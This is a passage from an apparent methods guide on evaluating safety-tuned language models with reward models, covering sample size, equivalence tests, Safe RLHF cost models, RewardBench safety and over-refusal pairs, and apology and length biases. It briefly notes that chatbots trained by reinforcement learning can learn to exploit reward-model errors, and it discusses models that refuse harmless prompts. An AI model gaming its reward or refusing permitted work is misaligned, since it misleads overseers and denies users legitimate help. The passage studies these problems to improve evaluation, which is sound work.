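
| Prompts | 95% interval near a 50% win rate | True win rate the study can detect with 80% power |
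|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 70% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 64% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 60% |
| 780 | ±3.5 points | 55% |

A study with only 50 prompts would detect a true 55% win rate about 11% of the time. Many prompt sets in published safety studies are about this small, including the 50 ordinary instructions in the 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues.

With ties, the standard error of the net win rate is √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n), where w and l are the shares of wins and losses. For 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, the net win rate is 10%, with an interval of about ±14 points, so the true net win rate could easily be zero. For a mean score difference, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

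The standard interval is also slightly too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true results. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The error is worst when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a tuned model wins on all 50 harmful prompts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model is certain to win every time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 93% to 100%. The two methods barely differ near 50%, but the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason not to use it.

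All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Five rewordings of one question are closer to one prompt than to five, so treating them as five makes the interval too narrow. When Miller corrected for related questions in a reading test, the standard error roughly tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

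Several responses to the same prompt are not independent, but averaging them into one result per prompt still makes the comparison more precise. In one of Miller's worked examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

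A study that compares six tuned models with a reference model on seven prompt sets makes 42 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that corrects for this, calculates intervals and power, and runs paired tests. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

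More prompts reduce only sampling error, not any bias in the reward model.

### Showing that quality has not dropped

Researchers who study safety tuning usually want to show that nothing got worse, and many do so by reporting no significant difference. Suppose the tuned model wins on 22 of 50 ordinary prompts, or 44%. The 95% interval runs from about 30% to 58%, so the difference from 50% is not significant, but the interval also includes 30%, which would be a severe loss of quality. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes reading such a result as "no difference" as a common mistake across the life and natural sciences. The mistake also favours weak studies, because researchers who use fewer prompts are more likely to find no significant difference.

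An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of equal quality. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, called two one-sided tests. Before collecting data, researchers choose an equivalence margin based on the smallest difference they would care about. They then use one test to check whether the data rule out a decline as large as the margin, and the other to check the same for an improvement. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can claim equivalence within that margin. In practice, they check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

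Suppose the margin is 5 points either side of a 50% win rate. In the example above, the 90% interval is 32% to 56%, so the result does not establish equivalence. Even with a measured win rate of exactly 50%, the study would need at least 271 prompts for the interval to fit between 45% and 55%. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the models are equal, it would need about 860. If the researchers only want to rule out a decline, they can drop the test for improvement and would need about 620 for the same chance. A margin of 10 points reduces all these prompt counts to about a quarter.

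The margin depends on how much quality a developer would give up for safety, so no formula can supply it. Researchers also have to set it before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find a margin that fits. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model has damaged it, declares its margin in advance and says it will not treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

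A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models had significant gaps, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four counted as performing equivalently in both languages. This is reassuring only if 10 points was a sensible margin.

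*TextSeal* (2026) shows how to analyze results with ties. It introduces a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in generated text, and human raters compared watermarked responses with ordinary ones. Among the pairs with a clear preference, they chose the watermarked text 50.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. The study also ran an equivalence test, with a 5% margin, on the difference between the two preference shares, counting ties in the total. Because that difference is a net win rate, the margin corresponds to only 2.5 points on the ordinary win-rate scale.

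*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a useful check, which is to compare two samples from the same model. In a reward-model study, researchers can generate two sets of responses from the reference model with different random seeds. The win rate between the sets should be close to 50%, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

### Thresholds: the OPT-350M study

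The fourth summary, the share of responses above a threshold, is the easiest to misread. Pant used it to compare OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta with about 350 million parameters, with three tuned versions of the same model. One was trained to imitate preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), one was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one had SFT followed by DPO. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 prompts.

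| Version | Harmless (score of −3 or more) | Mean score, harmful prompts | Helpful (score above −2) | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT and DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

Pant reports that DPO lowered harmlessness by 14.29%, a relative figure that represents a drop of three responses out of 50. A drop that small cannot be statistically significant here. Even if exactly three responses changed category and all three got worse, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four. The reported 4.76% gain in harmlessness for the combined version is a single response. But the combined version gave 33 helpful responses and the untuned model gave 11, a gap too large for chance to explain however the changes fell across the 50 prompts.

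On harmful prompts, the threshold and the mean rank the versions differently. The combined version has a larger share of harmless responses than the untuned model but a lower mean score, and the reverse is true for DPO. The four means lie within 0.16 points of one another, so the result is best read as no clear change in safety. On ordinary prompts, both measures rank the four versions in the same order.

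The labels are a bigger problem than the sample size. The same reward model was used to label both harmlessness and helpfulness, with a different cut-off for each. A response that scores −2.5 counts as harmless if the prompt came from the harmful set and as unhelpful if it came from the ordinary set. The score measures how much the reward model's training data favoured such responses overall, which is neither harmlessness nor helpfulness. Pant notes that the untuned model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant responses, which received very low scores. An empty response to a request for help with a murder harms nobody, but it counts as harmful if it scores below −3, so some of the responses labelled harmful may only have been poor ones.

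Pant's cut-offs may not suit other prompts, because preference data don't determine the offset for each prompt, meaning the constant added to all of its scores. To test how well cut-offs transfer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the responses in half of a dataset. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35% of the responses in the other half, but on a second dataset, five of the six kept between 46 and 60%.

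Pant's four versions answered the same prompts, so the cut-offs were equally unsuitable for all of them. The comparison between versions is therefore more informative than any single percentage, and a figure such as "42% harmless" should not be compared with results from other studies.

Counting wins would have avoided the cut-offs but not the last problem, the use of one dataset at every stage. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, supplied the test prompts, the tuned versions' training data and part of the reward model's training data. The test prompts came from a separate portion of the dataset, so the tuned versions had not trained on them. But those versions learned to imitate the responses that HH-RLHF's labellers preferred, and the reward model learned partly from the same labellers to score such responses highly. Some of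 the rise in helpfulness from 22% to 66% may reflect these shared preferences. To find out how much, a researcher would need prompts from another source and a reward model that had not trained on HH-RLHF.

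## Choosing a reward model: training labels and benchmark accuracy

Two reward models with the same architecture can score the same refusal very differently, one high and one low, if their labellers were asked different questions. Labellers asked which response they prefer overall have to weigh usefulness against harm, and the reward model learns their average trade-off. Those asked only which response is more useful will sometimes pick one that helps with a crime. Before using a reward model as an evaluator, researchers need to know both what its labellers were asked to judge and how accurately it predicts their choices.

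### Mixed labels in the OpenAssistant reward model

Pant used the later version of OpenAssistant's reward model. Its developers trained an early version on comparisons of answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. For the later version, they added the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both versions start from the same 435-million-parameter DeBERTa model, so comparing them gives a fair idea of the effect of the extra labels.

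Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, made that comparison. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every HH-RLHF text for 19 yes-or-no features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that the dataset should teach. The other 17 were traits a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the scores:

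score = prompt effect + sum of β over the features present + error

The prompt effect accounts for any constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. Each β then estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

In the early version, β for harmlessness was −0.85, so harmless text scored lower than otherwise similar harmful text. In the later version it was 2.09, the largest positive effect, ahead of protecting privacy, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If a clumsy but harmless response and an eloquent but harmful one are alike in every other feature, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the harmless one about a 10% chance of being preferred under the early version and a 78% chance under the later version.

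Bianchi and colleagues appear to have used the early version, yet their tuned models still won more often on harmful prompts. Both results can be right, because the regression includes refusal as a separate feature, so the −0.85 is not the score for a refusal. HH-RLHF's conversations also differ from the instructions in Bianchi and colleagues' test sets. Still, the regression result makes those wins look like weaker evidence that the evaluator scored safety highly, since the tuned models may have won by writing tidier text.

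The added labels also brought the scores closer to human choices, though not very close. The early version agreed with HH-RLHF's labellers on 57% of pairs. The later version agreed on only 74%, even though it had trained on those same pairs. On 8% of pairs, only the early version agreed with the labellers.

Labelling errors may explain some of the remaining 26%. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it found a difference, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues conclude that many disputed pairs have noisy labels or nearly identical responses. They also warn that some of the feature labels change with the language model that assigns them, so the exact coefficients are less reliable than the change of sign for harmlessness.

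### Two rankings of the same pair

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) avoided mixing helpfulness and harmlessness by collecting separate labels for each. Their paid labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness (clarity, relevance and quality) and once for harmlessness, ignoring one criterion while they judged the other.

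In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B follows the request more fully and is better structured. B ranks higher on helpfulness and A on harmlessness. A labeller who could give only one ranking would have to decide which matters more, and another labeller might decide differently.

The agreement figures support this explanation. Labellers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of single overall preferences. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. In quality checks, the researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the single ones. However, labellers had trouble understanding the separate criteria at first, so the researchers wrote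 detailed guides, and only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If two labellers judge independently and agree on 69% of pairs, no model can predict a single labeller's choice on more than about 81% of them. With 61.65% agreement, the limit is about 74%. The limit is therefore higher with separate labels.

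### The reward model and the cost model

Dai and colleagues trained two models on these labels, both starting from LLaMA 7B. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings with the usual pairwise loss, where R is its score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

reward loss = −log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings, and a higher cost C means a more harmful response. Its loss also uses the safe and unsafe labels:

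cost loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here s₁ is the safety label of the more harmful response, and s₂ is that of the less harmful one. Each is +1 if labellers marked the response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe.

The extra terms give the cost model a meaningful zero, which most reward models lack. Dai and colleagues explain these terms by imagining a response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. An unsafe response should count as more harmful than this imaginary one, and a safe response as less harmful.

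Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which total about 0.49. If we add 5 to both costs, the first term stays the same, but the total rises to about 4.07 because the safe response now has a cost of 4. Training would correct that shift, whereas a purely pairwise loss would be unchanged by it. A study can therefore classify responses with a cost above zero as unsafe and count them. This cut-off has a much better basis than Pant's cut-off of −3.

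The two models were built mainly to train a chatbot. Over three rounds, the researchers used them to turn Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, into a series of models called Beaver. Training raised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost grew when responses were too harmful and shrank when they were safe enough.

The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, using seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one quality but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable method. A general reward model's single score has a similar fixed trade-off built in.

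### Using the two models as evaluators

Each round of training had its own reward and cost models, so scores from different rounds were not comparable. For evaluation, Dai and colleagues trained a unified reward model and a unified cost model on equal amounts of preference data from all three rounds. The table gives the accuracy of these two models on test data.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
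|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified models rank pairs a little less accurately than the single-round models, probably because their data are more varied. Given how often labellers disagree, an accuracy of 73.95% is not far from the highest a model could reach. The cost model is much better at classifying responses as safe or unsafe than at ranking two responses by harm, and many pairs contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones, which differ little in harm.

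The unified models scored about half of Alpaca-7B's responses above zero cost and about half below. The first two rounds lowered the responses' costs, and the third raised their rewards while most stayed harmless. The share of responses that human labelers marked as harmful also fell, from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final Beaver model.

People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses directly, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The table shows the final model's gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rate each gain implies on the standard Elo scale.

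| Criterion | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 (80%) | +363.86 (89%) |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 (82%) | +237.98 (80%) |

Dai and colleagues describe the two sets of judgements as almost consistent. Both show large gains, but they differ by 119 points on helpfulness, which is not a small gap. The test prompts came largely from safety categories and deliberate attacks, so the gains are weak evidence of improvement on everyday requests.

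The unified models also do not measure Beaver independently, because they were trained on the same labels that guided its training. Some of the rise in their scores was therefore inevitable, as with Pant's use of HH-RLHF at every stage. GPT-4 was not used in the training, so its evaluation is a more useful check.

### Why a helpfulness model should mark down a correct refusal

A labeller who ranks responses only by helpfulness should put a complete guide to a crime above a polite refusal, and a reward model that has learned properly from such labels will score them in the same order. The refusal's low score is correct as a measure of helpfulness, but researchers studying safety may have meant to measure something else.

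*RewardBench* (Lambert and colleagues) shows the effect in its safety pairs, most of which have a refusal as the better response. The first released Beaver reward model had an accuracy of 29.4% on these pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. The matching cost model scored 81.8%, a figure that makes sense only if the benchmark counted the lower cost as the win. The later OpenAssistant model, with its mixed labels, scored 75.1%.

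Someone choosing from the leaderboard would reject the Beaver reward model, whose overall score of 45.4 is the lowest in the table. Its safety result doesn't justify rejecting it, but its other results do. It scored 28.7% on difficult chat pairs, where the worse response looks good but answers a slightly different question, and 34.6% on reasoning. Training on helpfulness labels can't explain these low scores. The OpenAssistant model did no better, with 22.8% and 34.0%, which is worrying for any study that used it to show that safety tuning had preserved response quality.

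Suppose a reference model complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 40, while the tuned model refuses all 100. A perfect helpfulness reward model would score the tuned model lower on about 60 prompts. If the two models split the remaining 40 evenly, the tuned model's win rate is 20%. A perfect harmlessness reward model would give it 80% for the same responses.

A helpfulness model is therefore suited to prompts that both language models ought to answer. Its low scores for refusals are an advantage on borderline prompts, such as a question about how to kill weeds, because a refusal there should score below an answer. A cost model is better for harmful prompts, but it barely detects over-refusal, because its labellers' definition of harm did not cover unnecessary refusals.

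Safety tuning does not necessarily lower helpfulness scores, even on harmful prompts. The final Beaver model rarely produced harmful responses, yet people rated it far more helpful than Alpaca-7B on a test full of unsafe requests. Its safe responses presumably offered more than a bare refusal, and Alpaca-7B was a weak baseline.

### How RewardBench tests refusals

Most developers do not publish separate reward and cost models, so researchers usually have to find out how a general reward model scores refusals. *RewardBench* includes 740 safety pairs that can be used for a quick check.

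In 490 of the pairs, the better response is a refusal. These pairs cover 100 requests for dangerous content, 100 for offensive content, 154 unsafe prompts from *XSTest* and 136 questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. The other 250 pairs use harmless *XSTest* prompts that contain an alarming word, and the better response answers the prompt. Testing whether a reward model can distinguish a good refusal from a bad one requires both kinds of pair.

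The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested. StableLM is a chat model that they used as a reward model.

| Model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, answer | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 |
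| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 82.6 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 39.0 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 90.4 | 60.2 |

ArmoRM and Starling usually rate refusals above harmful answers and real answers above needless refusals. StableLM tends to rate refusals higher whether or not the prompt is harmful, and Ziya tends to rate compliance higher. StableLM has a respectable overall safety score of 82.6 even though it rated the refusal higher on 43% of the harmless prompts. For a safety study, accuracy on the harmless *XSTest* prompts matters more than the overall safety score.

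Small decisions about training data can change these results. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of the chat model Zephyr that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The version trained on data with the refusals filtered out scored 61.0 on safety, and the other scored 74.3.

### What later benchmarks add

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model has seen them in training. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

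The safety subset of *RewardBench 2* has a serious limitation for studies of over-refusal, because the correct response is always a refusal. Each of its 450 items contains one refusal and three responses that comply, so an evaluator that always scored refusals highest would get 100%. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response refuses because of the health risks. Many sensible people would want that question answered. The original *RewardBench*, which includes 250 harmless prompts, is still the better test of whether a reward model recognises needless refusals.

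Another new part, called Ties, checks how a reward model treats several equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. This test is useful for comparing a tuned model with a reference model, because a reward model with strong arbitrary preferences will count many pairs of equally good responses as wins or losses.

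Malik and colleagues also trained over 100 reward models, which makes the influence of labels easy to see. The models in the rows below start from the same language model but use different preference data. The Tulu set contains 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork set has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections.

| Preference data | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3 | 81.1 |
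| Skywork | 62.9 | 88.0 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 |

The Skywork-trained version has a higher safety score than the Tulu-trained one, but it scores more than 11 points lower on spotting factual errors. That makes it the worse choice for a researcher who mainly needs to check ordinary answers.

Three other benchmarks test for different weaknesses. *RM-Bench* (2024) takes prompts from *RewardBench* and varies the style and length of the responses to test whether a reward model can still pick the correct one. RMB, also from 2024, uses real users' prompts and has an LLM judge choose the better response, so a high score means agreement with that judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, and the other contains correct and incorrect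 answers to standard test questions. Of all these, the human part of PPE comes closest to measuring which response ordinary users would prefer.

### Which open reward models score highest

The table shows some of the strongest open reward models in Malik and colleagues' results, with two LLM judges for comparison.

| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
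| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 72.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 81.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 76.2 | 93.1 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

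These results are from 2025, and both judges have much stronger successors, so a new study should check a current leaderboard before choosing a model. The model with the highest average has only 8 billion parameters, and even the 3-billion-parameter model is close to the others on safety.

The safety scores do little to separate the leading models. With 450 items, a score of about 96% has a margin of error of around 2 points, so 95.8 and 96.9 are effectively equal. The scores also don't prove that the open models judge refusals better than Gemini or Claude. Those two may have favoured a useful answer to some debatable requests, and a test with no harmless prompts can't distinguish that from a failure to recognise danger. High scores don't rule out length bias or social bias, which need separate tests.

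Some newer reward models let researchers define what counts as unsafe. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained one that takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A separate reward model scores helpfulness, much as in the work of Dai and colleagues. On pairs from Safe RLHF, the safety model picked the safer response 76.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for Llama Guard 3, although the safety model's training data included data from the same source.

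The written policy partly controls the score. Jiang and colleagues took responses that broke a single rule, and the model marked 84.3% of them as unsafe under the strict policy. Deleting the rule lowered that figure by only 12.5 points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. The model evidently applies a default standard of what is unsafe where the policy has no rule, so a researcher who wants it to accept something should explicitly permit it in the policy.

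### Ranking responses, ranking models and guiding training

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks the responses within a single benchmark item. Researchers running a safety study need the reward model to rank two language models, and developers may need it to guide training. A reward model can do one of these tasks well and another poorly.

Suppose the tuned model gives the better response on 60 of 100 prompts, and the evaluator is right 75% of the time whichever model is better. The evaluator will pick the tuned model on 45 of the 60 prompts where its response is better and on 10 of the 40 where it is worse, for a measured win rate of 55%. The ranking is still correct, but the tuned model's margin over 50% has fallen from 10 points to 5, so the study needs about 780 prompts to detect it instead of 200.

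If the errors favour one model, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator gives lower scores for some habit of the tuned model, such as opening with a warning. It correctly ranks only 36 of the 60 pairs in which the tuned model's response is better, but 39 of the 40 in which the reference model's is better. Its accuracy is again 75%, yet the tuned model's measured win rate is 37% instead of 60%. Safety tuning changes a model's habits in consistent ways, so such errors are a real risk, and benchmark accuracy can't reveal them.

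The researchers behind these benchmarks have mostly tested whether a reward model's score predicts how well it helps improve a language model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 responses to every prompt. Average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen responses (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). *RM-Bench* also reports that reward models with higher scores tend to choose better responses in coding and mathematics. These results are encouraging for people who use reward models for evaluation, but the candidates all come from one language model and share its habits, so the test cannot show whether a reward model favors one language model's style over another's.

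Benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard algorithm. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. The language model was a version of Tulu 3, and these reward models had either started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, or been trained on different prompts.

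*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* goes further, reporting that among top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse results after training. This seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between *RewardBench 2* and the other benchmarks, including both parts of PPE. But their 17 reward models differed widely in quality, and almost any sensible test can separate good models from bad ones. Top models differ less, and their developers may have tuned them to the original *RewardBench*. Malik and colleagues also suspect such tuning, because scores on the two versions of *RewardBench* matched less well for other developers' models than for their own.

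*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks as predictors of later performance. Its own ranking of reward models was the best predictor but still a weak one, correlating at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The other two benchmarks reached at most 0.09 and 0.14.

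A reward model that gives poor results in training may still work as an evaluator. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the chatbot in whatever direction raises its score, so the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the reward model that rarely matter in ordinary text. A safety-tuned model that never trained against the evaluator has not been optimized to exploit that evaluator's errors. If it did train against the evaluator, or against a closely related reward model with the same training labels, its scores are suspect however well the evaluator does on benchmarks.

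None of these results directly measures how well a reward model ranks a safety-tuned model against its untuned version. Researchers can test this on a small scale with a few pairs of models that people have already compared, such as an untuned model and one known to over-refuse. They can then check whether the reward model ranks each pair the same way people did on each kind of prompt.

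## Testing a reward model for length, style and refusal biases

A reward model that strongly favors long answers can still compare two language models fairly if their answers are about the same length. The bias then raises both scores by about the same amount and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. It distorts the win rate only if safety tuning has made the answers longer or shorter. The same is true of a bias toward apologies, warnings or a particular writing style.

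### When a bias moves the win rate

For two responses to the same prompt, we can write the effect of a simple bias as:

score difference = difference in quality + bias × difference in the feature

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word, regardless of content. If the tuned model answers in 40 words and the reference model in 100, the tuned model scores 0.6 points lower because of length alone. For two equally good answers, this lowers the predicted chance that a person would prefer the tuned model's answer from 50% to 35%. If the lengths differ at random and neither model's answers are longer on average, the bias mostly adds noise, which moves the win rate towards 50%.

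Researchers can therefore start by comparing the two models' average word counts on each prompt set, and the share of responses that contain an apology, a warning or an expression of doubt. They shouldn't assume the direction of the change, because it depends on the safety data. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a base model's refusals averaged 17 words when it was trained on fixed refusals, and 71 words when it was trained instead on responses that explain why a request is harmful.

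The table gives the direction in which each change would move the tuned model's win rate.

| Change after safety tuning | If the reward model favours | Tuned model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter refusals | Long responses | Falls |
| Shorter refusals | Short responses | Rises |
| Longer explanations | Long responses | Rises |
| Longer explanations | Short responses | Falls |
| More apologies | Apologetic wording | Rises, even if harmful text follows |
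| More apologies | Responses without apologies | Falls |
| More warnings and hedges | Confident, direct answers | Falls |

### Matched pairs

To find out which rows apply, researchers can score pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred responses from both models, covering harmful, ordinary and borderline prompts.
2. Make a copy of each response and change one feature, for example by adding an apology at the start.
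3. Score the original and the copy, and record how often the copy scores higher and by how much.
4. Make the same change to all of one model's responses and recalculate the win rate against the other model's unchanged responses. Then do it the other way round.

The fourth step is especially important for reward models because they rarely produce ties. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for an apology would score the apologetic copy higher every time in step 3, but that bonus would rarely change which of two different responses scores higher.

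Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran both kinds of test on 11 LLM judges, but on no reward models. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In the apology test, they added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an otherwise unchanged response. In one example, the apology is followed by the tweets the user wanted, which claim that chemtrails are real. The apology doesn't make such a response safer, so a good judge should call the two versions a tie.

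The table shows results for six of the judges. The middle column is the net win rate of the apologetic copy over the original. The last column is the change in a model's win rate when all its responses begin with the apology.

| LLM judge | Apologetic copy against original | Change in model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 points |
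| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +6 points |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The effect is much smaller in the realistic comparison, but one empty sentence still produced a 15-point difference, which is larger than the real differences many safety studies could hope to detect. Command R moved in the opposite direction, so changing judges could reverse a study's result. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

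These judges are now old, and their figures can't be applied to reward models, but reward models probably share the underlying problem. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so an evaluator that has only learned to recognise apologies will agree with human labels most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily more robust. Reward models learn from preference data that contains many apologetic refusals, so they could also learn to rely on apologies.

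Reward models have no bias toward whichever response comes first, because they score one response at a time. With the LLM judges, which compared two responses, swapping the order moved win rates by up to 29 points.

### Length bias has changed direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models and found that the newer ones favour short responses. Older reward models tended to favour long responses, and many researchers still assume that all reward models do.

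The researchers used school mathematics problems because a correct answer stays correct at any length. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then rewrote the correct answer as a longer version, averaging 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the long version.

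| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (later version) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Comparing each correct answer with an incorrect one makes this a fair test, because a reader may reasonably prefer a concise correct answer to a long-winded one but should prefer either to a wrong answer. The OpenAssistant model did no better than guessing unless the correct answer was the longer one. The other four models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length, and call the result an overcorrection.

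The choice of reward model can therefore determine whether longer explanations raise or lower scores in a safety study. Pant's study, which used the OpenAssistant model, limited responses to 50 tokens, so long responses could gain little advantage. But the untuned model's empty responses may have scored lower partly because they were short.

A correlation between score and length would not have shown the reversal. Across *RewardBench 2*, scores from the Skywork Llama model still rise with response length (a rank correlation of 0.267), as do those from the AllenAI model (0.369). Longer responses in that benchmark may simply be better on average, or may come from prompts that receive higher scores overall. Matched pairs are a better test for bias because they hold the prompt and the correctness of the answer fixed.

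### Padded and terse refusals

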